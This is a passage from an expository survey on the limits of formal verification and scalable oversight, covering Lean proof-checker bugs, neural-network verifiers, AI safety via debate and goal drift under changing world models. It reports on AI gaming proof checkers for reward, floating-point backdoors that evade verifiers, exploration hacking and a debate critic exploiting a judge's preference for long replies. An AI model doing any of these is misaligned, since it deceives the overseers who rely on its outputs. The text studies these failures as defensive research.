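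Multiplying the two checkers' failure rates would understate the risk, because an attacker who knows of a bug in each can design one proof that exploits both. Multiplying would also have understated the risk for the A320's two ways of detecting the ground.

### A false proof with two blue check marks

In September, Trail of Bits described a flaw outside Lean's kernel. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the company found a way to write a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's editor showed two blue check marks beside it, the usual sign of an accepted proof.

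A Lean proof can run a calculation as compiled code and adopt the result as an axiom. The flaw was in a function that extracts part of a string. For a request for one byte at an enormous position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Trail of Bits used both results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, then derived the theorem from that contradiction.

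Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) lists two repairs. The first stopped the function from reading memory the program had already released, and the developers merged it about three hours after the report. The second came five days after the report and made the compiled code agree with the definition.

The check marks were misleading because they mean only that the kernel accepted a proof from the axioms in use, and one of those axioms was false. A command that prints a theorem's axioms would have listed it.

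AI models have also helped people find bugs in the kernel. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol just before the Collatz repository appeared. In September the developers closed three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models and reported. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said of such bugs, "This is going to keep happening." Lawrence Paulson acknowledges in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

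Exploiting these kernel bugs takes deliberate effort, so they are little danger to mathematicians checking their own work, but they matter more for AI-written proofs. Klaus and colleagues are right that an AI cannot compromise soundness as long as the kernel is sound, but an AI may be good at finding bugs that make it unsound. The risk is greatest for developers who train an AI by rewarding accepted proofs, because the training would reward an exploit as much as a valid proof. The Collatz case makes it more concrete than it was in January that an AI could deceive its own user in this way, though it does not show that one has.

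### Comparator, independent kernels and human review

Developers and users have three main replies to these problems, and each one deals with different ways for a valid-looking proof to mislead:

| Reply | Misformalisation | False domain assumption | Drift of meaning | Unsound checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Only if the solver changed the statement | No | Only if the solver changed a definition | Blocks attempts to bypass the kernel |
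| Independent kernels | No | No | No | Yes, unless one proof fools them all |
| Human review of the statement | Yes, if the reviewer notices | Only if the statement includes it | Only if people repeat the review | No |

Lean FRO's *Comparator* is a tool for judging proofs from a solver who may be trying to cheat. It works as follows:

1. A trusted person writes a challenge file that states the theorem without a proof.
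2. The solver submits a file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, to prevent code in the submission from interfering with the verdict.
4. It checks that the two statements, and all the definitions they use, are identical.
5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, usually Lean's three standard ones.
6. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

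Step 4 would catch a solver who redefined "plus", and step 5 would reject Trail of Bits' proof because of its extra axiom. But a proof that exploited the July kernel bug could pass all six steps, because the kernel in step 6 had the same bug. Comparator is also not enough on its own when the solver has to supply an answer as well as a proof. For example, if the challenge is to replace X in "the conjecture is true if and only if X" with "true" or "false", the solver can instead replace X with the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial. Lean FRO therefore requires a further check of such answers, possibly by a person.

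Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* counts unreviewed AI output among proofs that may be malicious, and for these it recommends running Comparator with several kernels. Lean now comes with five, two of which have themselves been verified. How differently the kernels were written matters more than how many there are. The checker lean4lean had the July bug too because it is derived from the official kernel, according to its page on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site. Even separate programs can share a mistake. The checker nanoda, for example, also accepted one of the false proofs that prompted the September repairs. The Arena gives every checker the same invalid proofs. In late November the official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, though the tests can only cover errors that somebody has thought of.

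Only human review can establish that the theorem is the one people wanted. This review takes far less time than reading a proof, but the reviewer must also read the definitions that the statement uses. Anyone who read only a theorem about polynomials with odd coefficients would have missed the mistake in the definition. Reviewers of Formal Conjectures must know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, and the audit still found 14 bad statements in 100. Small test theorems can help. For example, trying to prove that 1 + x has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition.

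Writing the statement before anyone has a proof also helps, because nobody can then adjust it to suit the proof. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, the Lean version of the proof used a statement that was already in Formal Conjectures.

Reviewers may have to recheck a statement after an update to Lean's mathematical library, because the update can change the statement's meaning without changing its text. Formal Conjectures avoids this in its benchmark releases by fixing the library version. That works for mathematics, where a library defines the terms, but it cannot fix the meaning of a word such as "user" or "harm", which depends on the world outside the library.

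The table's second column is nearly empty because none of the three replies covers the machine a program runs on. The lean-zip theorem could have passed all three with the memory bug in the runtime still undetected. Gopinathan's agent found the bug by running the program.

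## Neural networks verified on paper and run on real hardware

The gap between a proved program and the machine that runs it is wider for neural networks. Nobody writes the rules a network follows. Instead, training produces a long list of numbers, the network's *parameters*, which the computer multiplies and adds to get an answer. A *neural-network verifier* is a program that tries to prove properties of a trained network. Most verifiers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but the computer rounds after almost every step.

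### What a verifier proves

The usual property is *robustness*. An image classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the label with the highest one. An attacker can sometimes change the label by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Given an image x* and a number ε, a verifier tries to prove that this cannot happen nearby:

for every x with distance(x, x*) ≤ ε, label(x) = label(x*)

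Distance often means the largest change to any single pixel. The theorem covers one image and its neighbours, so each new image needs a new proof. Engineers also verify properties specific to a task. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property to verify is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

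The simplest method of proof is *interval analysis*, which replaces every number with a range. Take an image of two pixels, x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 4, and a network with two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The network answers "cat" if h₁ − h₂ is positive and "dog" otherwise. Here h₁ − h₂ is 10 − 2 = 8, so the answer is "cat". Now let each pixel change by up to ε:

| Quantity | Range when ε = 1 | Range when ε = 3 |
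|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 to 7 | 3 to 9 |
| x₂ | 3 to 5 | 1 to 7 |
| h₁ | 8 to 12 | 4 to 16 |
| h₂ | 0 to 4 | 0 to 8 |
| h₁ − h₂ | 4 to 12 | −4 to 16 |

For ε = 1 the result is always positive, which proves that the label stays "cat". For ε = 3 the range includes negative numbers, so the analysis can't prove that the label is safe. The label is safe, because the true value of h₁ − h₂ never falls below 2. The computed range is too wide because the analysis combines the lowest h₁, which needs a small x₁, with the highest h₂, which needs a large one. Verifiers can fix this by *branching*. If we cut the range of x₁ into four equal pieces and analyze each separately, the computed lower bound on h₁ − h₂ is 0.5 for every piece, which completes the proof.

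### How large a network verifiers can handle

Branching takes a lot of computation, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The best evidence on what size of network can be verified comes from an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, compared with hundreds of billions in large language models. That network came with only 18 tasks, some of which let just a single pixel change. In most of the other benchmarks, the networks have fewer than 4 million parameters. One benchmark is devoted to vision transformers, which share their basic design with today's language models, and its two networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Two other benchmarks include larger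 vision transformers, but only four or five input numbers vary in those.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It did less well on some image classifiers that their developer had trained to be easy to prove robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, it timed out on about 5% of 60,000 tasks, and on 14% of those for the worst network.

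Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample they had claimed to find. The winner did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built with Claude Code in two months, did neither. However, the organisers count a proof as wrong only if some tool produces a valid counterexample, so they may have missed some false proofs.

### Why the order of additions matters

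Computers store most non-integers as *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Just above 9 × 10¹⁵ it can represent only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶. As a result:

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0
1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) = 1

On paper the two sums are equal. A single neuron may add thousands of numbers, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides that work among many parallel units. Cordeiro and colleagues list several things that can change the order of addition, including the hardware, the algorithm a software library selects, and optimisations that merge layers of the network. ONNX, the standard file format for giving networks to verifiers, does not record this order.

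Rounding can break properties that are obvious on paper. In exact arithmetic, the function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use in their neurons, never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 15 the result is 0.9375, but at about 15.000003 it is 0.93749994.

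Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to defeat a verifier. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then searched the range of changes covered by the proof for an image that the running network labelled differently. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the network's arithmetic and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. One especially fast implementation, which had larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of them. Because they had deliberately made the images borderline, the failure rate for ordinary images would be much lower.

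### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that carefully accounting for rounding in a verifier's own calculations, as some verifiers do, is not enough. They call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its proofs hold for the network computed in exact arithmetic, and *practically sound* if its proofs hold for every output the deployed network can produce, whatever precision and order of operations its environment uses.

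The sum 1 + 1 + 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ shows how a computer's result can fall outside a range that is correct for exact arithmetic. Careful interval analysis rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Working from left to right, it gives a range from 2 to 2. But a computer that starts with 10¹⁶ and adds the 1s one at a time loses each to rounding and gets 0.

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a backdoor that makes nearly all its answers wrong. A small detector turns the backdoor on or off. It computes a sum that, like the one above, depends on the precision or the order of additions. The network is right 98.11% of the time with the backdoor off and 0.11% with it on. They ran the order-sensitive versions in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes (the number of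 images processed together). They then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations:

| What turns the backdoor on | Environments where it came on | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A change of precision | At the chosen precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy version | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

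Processing ten images at a time instead of one turned off the easy version of the backdoor on the same GPU with the same library. The hardest version never activated, so the verifiers' only failure in that case was not covering an order that the researchers had not observed. The precision backdoor and the harder order-sensitive one are stronger evidence, because verifiers missed behaviour that did occur. All of these attacks require tampering with the network's parameters, so they matter most to people who verify networks they got from someone else.

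Szász and colleagues also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation. Interval analysis is sure to cover every order of addition if it follows the orders that give the lowest and highest results, but there are too many to try. Even ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways. They prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find the lowest result. They suspect that finding it is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient method is likely to work in every case. They conclude that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed order of operations.

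This argument is about finding the exact extremes, and a verifier can make do with a looser limit. In any order, the rounding error in a sum of n numbers is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is about 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. For the four-number sum above this gives about 6.7, so the computed result must lie between −4.7 and 8.7, which includes the troublesome 0. The limit is cheap to calculate, but a verifier that works with such wide ranges will prove fewer networks robust.

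### Modelling the deployed arithmetic

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows how much such an allowance for rounding costs in practice. The method starts from a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast the gap between the top score and a rival score can shrink as the input changes. If the gap is m, no change of size ε can alter the label as long as m is greater than L × ε. Murray adds an allowance E for the rounding errors, both at the image itself and everywhere within ε of it:

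m > L × ε + E

Murray first checked whether the allowance was needed, using an existing, formally verified certifier that ignores rounding in the network. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, a search at the usual values of ε found no counterexamples for any certified test image. Murray then altered the parameters so that very large numbers had to cancel out. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the old certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the search found counterexamples for 24 of those approved. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it found 370 such images. Murray's new check certified no images on the altered networks at these values of ε.

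On ordinary networks, the check lowers the share of test images certified from 95.7% to 95.5% for handwritten digits and from 46.1% to 18.9% for CIFAR-10. Running the CIFAR-10 network at higher precision to measure some of the error brings its share back up to 33%. At 16-bit precision, the check certifies no images.

So the arithmetic gap can be closed, at least for networks of this size, but doing so adds to the trusted base:

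- The model of the arithmetic has to match the machine. Murray assumes that every operation rounds separately to the nearest number and that very small numbers survive. TensorFlow, a popular library, turns the smallest ones into zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so Murray ran the networks with other software.
- The theory does not cover operations that a chip fuses together or routines written for particular hardware.
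- A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but the certifier that applies it is a separate, unverified program of about 2,000 lines of Python.

Assuming that a particular chip and library round in a certain way is still an improvement on assuming that a network computes with real numbers, which is false on every ordinary computer. The rounding assumption can be true, and engineers can test it. They would have to test it again after each update, because a new version of the library could make it false without any change to the network or the proof.

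A more direct approach is to verify the code that runs. Manino and colleagues gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 912 small C programs, ranging from single neurons to networks of 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%. The tools also rely on assumptions about how the computer manages memory and what its mathematical library does.

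Developers can instead make the deployed network easier to model. They can force a fixed order of operations, although *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking a network's outputs to within a tolerance, notes that removing such variation slows the network and takes considerable engineering work. They can also use whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order unless they overflow. Jia and Rinard favour this for some networks, and recommend that verifiers state what they require of the implementation. The 2026 competition now checks every counterexample by running the network on one fixed version of the ONNX software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in borderline cases still depends on that choice.

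### What counts as a small change to an image

A proof that matches the hardware exactly may still be about the wrong property. People want the label to stay the same as long as the picture shows the same thing, and a limit of ε on how much the picture may change expresses this poorly. A common value of ε is 2/255, which is less than 1% of a pixel's brightness range. Making a photograph 10% brighter far exceeds that limit, but the picture is still recognisable. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out that one change can leave the subject recognisable while another of equal size turns it into something else. Adjusting ε therefore either lets in harmful changes or excludes harmless ones.

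*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends ℓp robustness as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. This seems right, since a classifier that fails on changes nobody can see is unlikely to withstand a determined attacker. But users may mistake this minimum for full security. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that expectations about "guaranteed" robustness can themselves create security risks.

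The translation is harder still for text, which has no obvious measure of distance. One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns whether a chatbot recognises that someone is asking if it is human. Its designers generated paraphrases of each question, used a language model to turn every paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains those lists. The verifier then tries to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. A paraphrase the designers did not generate may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

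There is a similar problem with the images that a network receives in use. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that nobody has a precise definition of those images, so specifications usually cover small regions around the training images instead. A new photograph will normally be outside all of those regions. Murray's check takes only a few milliseconds, so a system could run it on each photograph as it arrives, but a stable label can still be wrong. In exact arithmetic, the method certifies 46% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but only 36% are both certified and correctly labelled. The other 10% have wrong labels, and the proof shows that small changes to the image will not correct them.

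## AI safety via debate: a proof about an idealised judge

A robustness proof needs a property that can be written as a formula. Nobody has such a formula for sound advice or honest research, so developers train AI systems on human judgements instead. This stops working when a task is too hard for people to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second AI to help the judge. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human reads the exchange and picks the winner, and training rewards each AI for winning.

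"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer the question of where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. Neither mentions beaches or temperatures, because a debater who has a decisive point makes that point instead. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

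### How one checked step decides a debate

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can settle a question that the judge could not. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are really 6. The judge can add and can test a single number, but has no time to test all 16. In each round Alice splits the range in half and gives a count for each half, and Bob picks the half he disputes:

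| Round | Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes in 1–16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 3 primes in 9–16 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 2 primes in 13–16 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 1 prime in 15–16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. Alice's counts for the two halves must add up to her claim, so a false total forces her to give a false count for at least one half. Bob chooses a half with a false count each round until one number is left. If Alice had said 6, she could have answered truthfully in every round. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take 100 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

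The general theorem concerns a judge who works in *polynomial time*, which means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Write H for the judge's verdict and x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on for the statements. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that … H(question, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = "Alice"

*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. A textbook result shows that every problem in PSPACE has the form above for some polynomial-time H, so a polynomial-time judge can settle any of them if both debaters play perfectly. A judge who only checks the answers of a single AI is limited to *NP*, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found.

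The theorem assumes that:

- The judge applies H without error.
- Both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power.
- Training finds this perfect play and doesn't drift away from it.

Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and discuss how each assumption could fail. For example, people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Two AIs might also learn to be honest, lose the ability to refute lies because they lack practice, and then start lying again.

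"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. But neither could lie about a pixel, and both searched for their moves with full access to the judge, so the experiment came close to assuming perfect play. The liar also had to commit to one false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

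### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described tests, many on physics problems, with human debaters and judges. They found rules to stop several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers, but had no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is at fault.

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and one hidden flaw. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 95 steps to have a 95% chance. Bob was supposed to make this unnecessary by pointing to the flaw, but if he can't find it, he can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument, and 99% of the time a judge who checks one step can't tell the two arguments apart, because the step holds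 in both.

Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test shows that the number has factors but doesn't find them. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there are no factors below X and that there are none above it. The opponent knows that one claim is false but would have to find a factor to tell which.

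Such arguments are also easy to build in ordinary language. The debater supports a doubtful answer with subclaims that are each probably true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, ten such independent subclaims have about a 99.9% chance of including at least one that is false, and the debater does not need to know which.

The theorem still holds, because it assumes Bob has unlimited computing power and so would find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with real debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could have verified with their own resources. They had hoped a judge could trust much more, including arguments far too long for anyone to write out.

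### Making Alice write everything down

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the argument takes T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T × log T. The number of questions put to people does not depend on T, and the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

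This solves the 100-step problem, because Bob can check all 100 steps himself. But the theorem assumes that there is a complete argument that a person could check from beginning to end, and that it is short enough for an AI to write. It also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict how people would judge each step.

A second theorem allows for people who do not always agree. Suppose the AIs are reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice excludes one study as flawed. She must state how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, the organisers ask many people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. Small errors can add up over a long argument, so the theorem assumes a limit on how sensitive the final result is to people's answers. If the probabilities of those answers shift by at most δ, the probability of the final result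 must shift by less than K × δ.

The number of human answers grows with K², so the method saves little work unless K is well below the square root of T. The number can also be very large even though it doesn't grow with T. At K = 1, the paper's constants give about 20 million answers to one disputed question. A practical version could accept a rougher estimate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version of this second theorem, with different constants, in Lean, so a mistake in the deduction is unlikely. But both versions define the right answer as whatever the human judgements imply. If most people share a mistaken belief about caffeine, the resulting conclusion counts as correct. The paper leaves open the problem of extending the results to a judge who is wrong about some questions.

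### Betting on where the flaw is

For the hardest tasks, a complete written argument may be too long even for an AI. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, therefore dropped that requirement. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability p is too low or too high. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. In this last round Alice receives

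(truth − p) if she said "too low", or (p − truth) if she said "too high"

where truth is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. Bob loses whatever she gains.

Now take the argument with one flaw in 100 steps, and let Bob give every step a probability of 99%. If Alice says "too low", she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other:

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Alice earns nothing on average, and Bob does not have to find the flaw. In earlier rounds, Alice earns points by predicting how Bob's estimates will contradict one another. The stakes grow from round to round, so if Bob lies about a true claim, he eventually loses more than he gained.

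The theorem has two parts. First, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average payoff close to the level that matches her rate of correct answers. Second, an honest Alice can secure a minimum payoff against any Bob if she can answer every subquestion and her argument is *stable*. Under the 2025 definition, an argument is stable if changing the probabilities of the subclaims by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρ × ε. The theorem set ρ at 1/2, so errors had to shrink at every level of the argument.

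A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in that theorem, a rare case in which the mathematics itself was wrong. In the corrected proof ρ can be greater than 1, which lets errors grow, but the payoff for honesty falls as they do. Two small arguments show what ρ measures:

- If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. Bob can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false and say that exactly one of them always is. The conclusion then fails every time.
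- If a conclusion needs any two of three subclaims, ρ is 1.5. With the same 10% errors, Bob can make the conclusion fail at most 15% of the time.

The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows like ρ to the power of the number of levels. With six levels, this is about a million debates for the first kind of argument and 11 for the second. Long mathematical proofs belong to the first kind, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking them in Lean instead.

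If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may be unable to win, but a liar gains no advantage, so the method is less useful but no less safe. However, one way to make arguments stable is to vote among many pieces of evidence, which works only if the pieces are independent. Safety then depends on their independence, which the protocol does not check.

If Alice can answer the subquestions on all but a fraction ε of questions, and her arguments are stable on all but a fraction ε, the corrected proof shows that she answers less than a fraction 5ε of questions wrongly once the two AIs reach *equilibrium*. At equilibrium, neither AI gains by changing strategy. The bound is an average over a given collection of questions, so she could still be wrong about a particular one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol with worst-case guarantees, under which honesty is the best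 strategy whatever the opponent does.

Reaching equilibrium is a further assumption. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run this procedure, because it requires the answers the debate is meant to find. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. He may also need a lot of computation, since the bound on his size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per level. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

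### A safety case with gaps

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out at the UK AI Security Institute what such an argument would need besides a theorem. They imagine an AI company that uses an AI to do research in an isolated data centre, in runs of about 12 hours, and wants to be sure that it is not sabotaging the results. Their case has four main claims:

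| Claim | What mathematics can contribute | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to debate well | AIs with limited computing power can reach equilibrium | This AI did reach it |
| Good debating means mostly correct answers | Debate gives nearly the same answers as a full argument tree | The full tree gives true answers |
| The error rate stays low during use | Little | Developers have set up continued training properly |
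| Errors at that rate cannot cause a disaster | The expected number of errors | The number of bad actions that sabotage would take |

The full argument tree in the second row contains every possible argument and counterargument, with human judgement at the end of each branch. It is far too large to run, so nobody can directly compare its answers with the truth. Buhl and colleagues describe one way it could go wrong. Alice might change the meaning of a word from one subclaim to the next, so that each subclaim holds on its own but the conclusion does not follow. Questioning separate copies of a debater would expose this, but prover-estimator debate does not include this step.

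They expect reliable human judgement to be among the hardest parts. Like the person at the off switch, the judge has to decide correctly. Systematic mistakes matter more than random ones, which training averages out. In practice AI models would imitate the human judges, so the imitation must be accurate too. Researchers can measure human errors in trial debates about mathematics, but people may make different errors on questions whose answers no one can look up.

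Another gap is *exploration hacking*, in which an AI avoids trying certain winning moves so that training cannot reinforce them. If Bob never tried his best counterarguments, training could appear to have reached equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues list possible tests, such as training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed and checking whether her rewards fall, but say they do not yet know how to rule the problem out.

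The last row of the table limits where the argument applies. Suppose the AI takes 10,000 actions per run and errs in 0.1% of them, or about ten. The safety case treats these errors as if an adversary had chosen them. Ten such errors may be tolerable if sabotage takes 50 coordinated actions, but not if it takes one. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

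### What experiments have found

Buhl and colleagues report that, in tests before 2026, debate improved judges' accuracy when the debaters could see information that the judge could not, but not when the debaters and the judge had much the same information. This is a serious limitation, since a superhuman AI's main advantage may be in reasoning about facts that everyone can see.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares how human and AI judges assess ten scientific and technological discoveries. It reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI models. The human judges corrected themselves through debate. Among AI judges given no prior opinion, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068). Neither result is strong, because in 40 experiments about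 two would reach p = 0.05 by chance. But a safety case that relies on AI models to imitate human judges needs evidence that they respond to debate as people do, and these results suggest that they don't. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raises a similar concern about biased judgement.

Training experiments bear on whether AIs learn to debate honestly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate kept a weaker AI judge's performance stable while it supervised a stronger model, but accuracy levelled off below what training on verified answers achieves. A debater that had the right answer was slow to learn how to convince the judge. In preliminary runs that did not limit the critic's replies, the critic soon dominated by exploiting the judge's preference for long replies. So telling the truth was not reliably the easier way to win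 on these tasks.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate. It also cites a 2025 comparison by Joshua Engels and colleagues of four games that model oversight. Debate had the highest success rate of the four at a fixed gap in ability between the overseer and the AI, but the rate fell in every game as the AI grew stronger.

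## Goals whose terms change meaning as the AI's model of the world changes

An AI's own terms can change meaning because the AI has learned more about the world. This can happen without anyone trying to cheat, unlike when a dishonest debater changes the meaning of a word between one subclaim and the next.

Suppose programmers build an AI that understands classical physics. They tell it to keep a room at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. The AI later adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal now refers to something missing from its model of the world. Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), gives this example and calls the problem an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of states and objects that a model of the world contains.

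### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

De Blanc's remedy is a translation, φ, that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several with different probabilities. If U gives the value of old states, the value of a new state x is the average over its translations:

U′(x) = E[U(φ(x))]

To find φ, a program also looks for a translation in the opposite direction, and adjusts both translations until each model can simulate the other. It translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. For every action, this result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The two models' predictions of what the sensors will show should also agree.

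In de Blanc's example, a robot believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. This is the best translation the program found in ten runs, with the values it gives for two goals:

| New square | Old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
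|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The robot still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The last column applies the same translation to a goal that de Blanc does not discuss. A robot told to stand on square 3 would now go to square 4. That is correct if its programmers meant "one step from the right end" and wrong if they meant "third from the left". Both descriptions fitted the same square in the old corridor, so the old goal can't be used to tell which one they meant. The goal of reaching the right end avoids this ambiguity because the robot can detect when it is there.

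De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the sensors and motors stay the same. Colthurst (2013) objects that translated values can jump suddenly between new states that hardly differ. One reply is that φ can smooth out these jumps by spreading a new state over several old ones, as it does with the middle square.

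### Model splintering

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, described a broader problem that he called *model splintering*. It occurs when the features on which people based a goal break down in the move to a new model. In Armstrong's formal setting, a model consists of:

- features, such as pressure or temperature
- a set of environments in which the model is supposed to work
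- probabilities for predicting some features from others.

A new model is a *refinement* if it covers everything the old one covered and predicts at least as well. Let q take each new environment to the old one it corresponds to, if there is one. A *refactoring* of the old reward R is a reward R* on the new features that agrees with R wherever the two models overlap:

R*(e) = R(q(e))

Many different rewards can satisfy this equation. The refinement *splinters* the reward if there isn't exactly one natural choice among them. "Natural" means roughly "simple", and Armstrong leaves open how to measure it.

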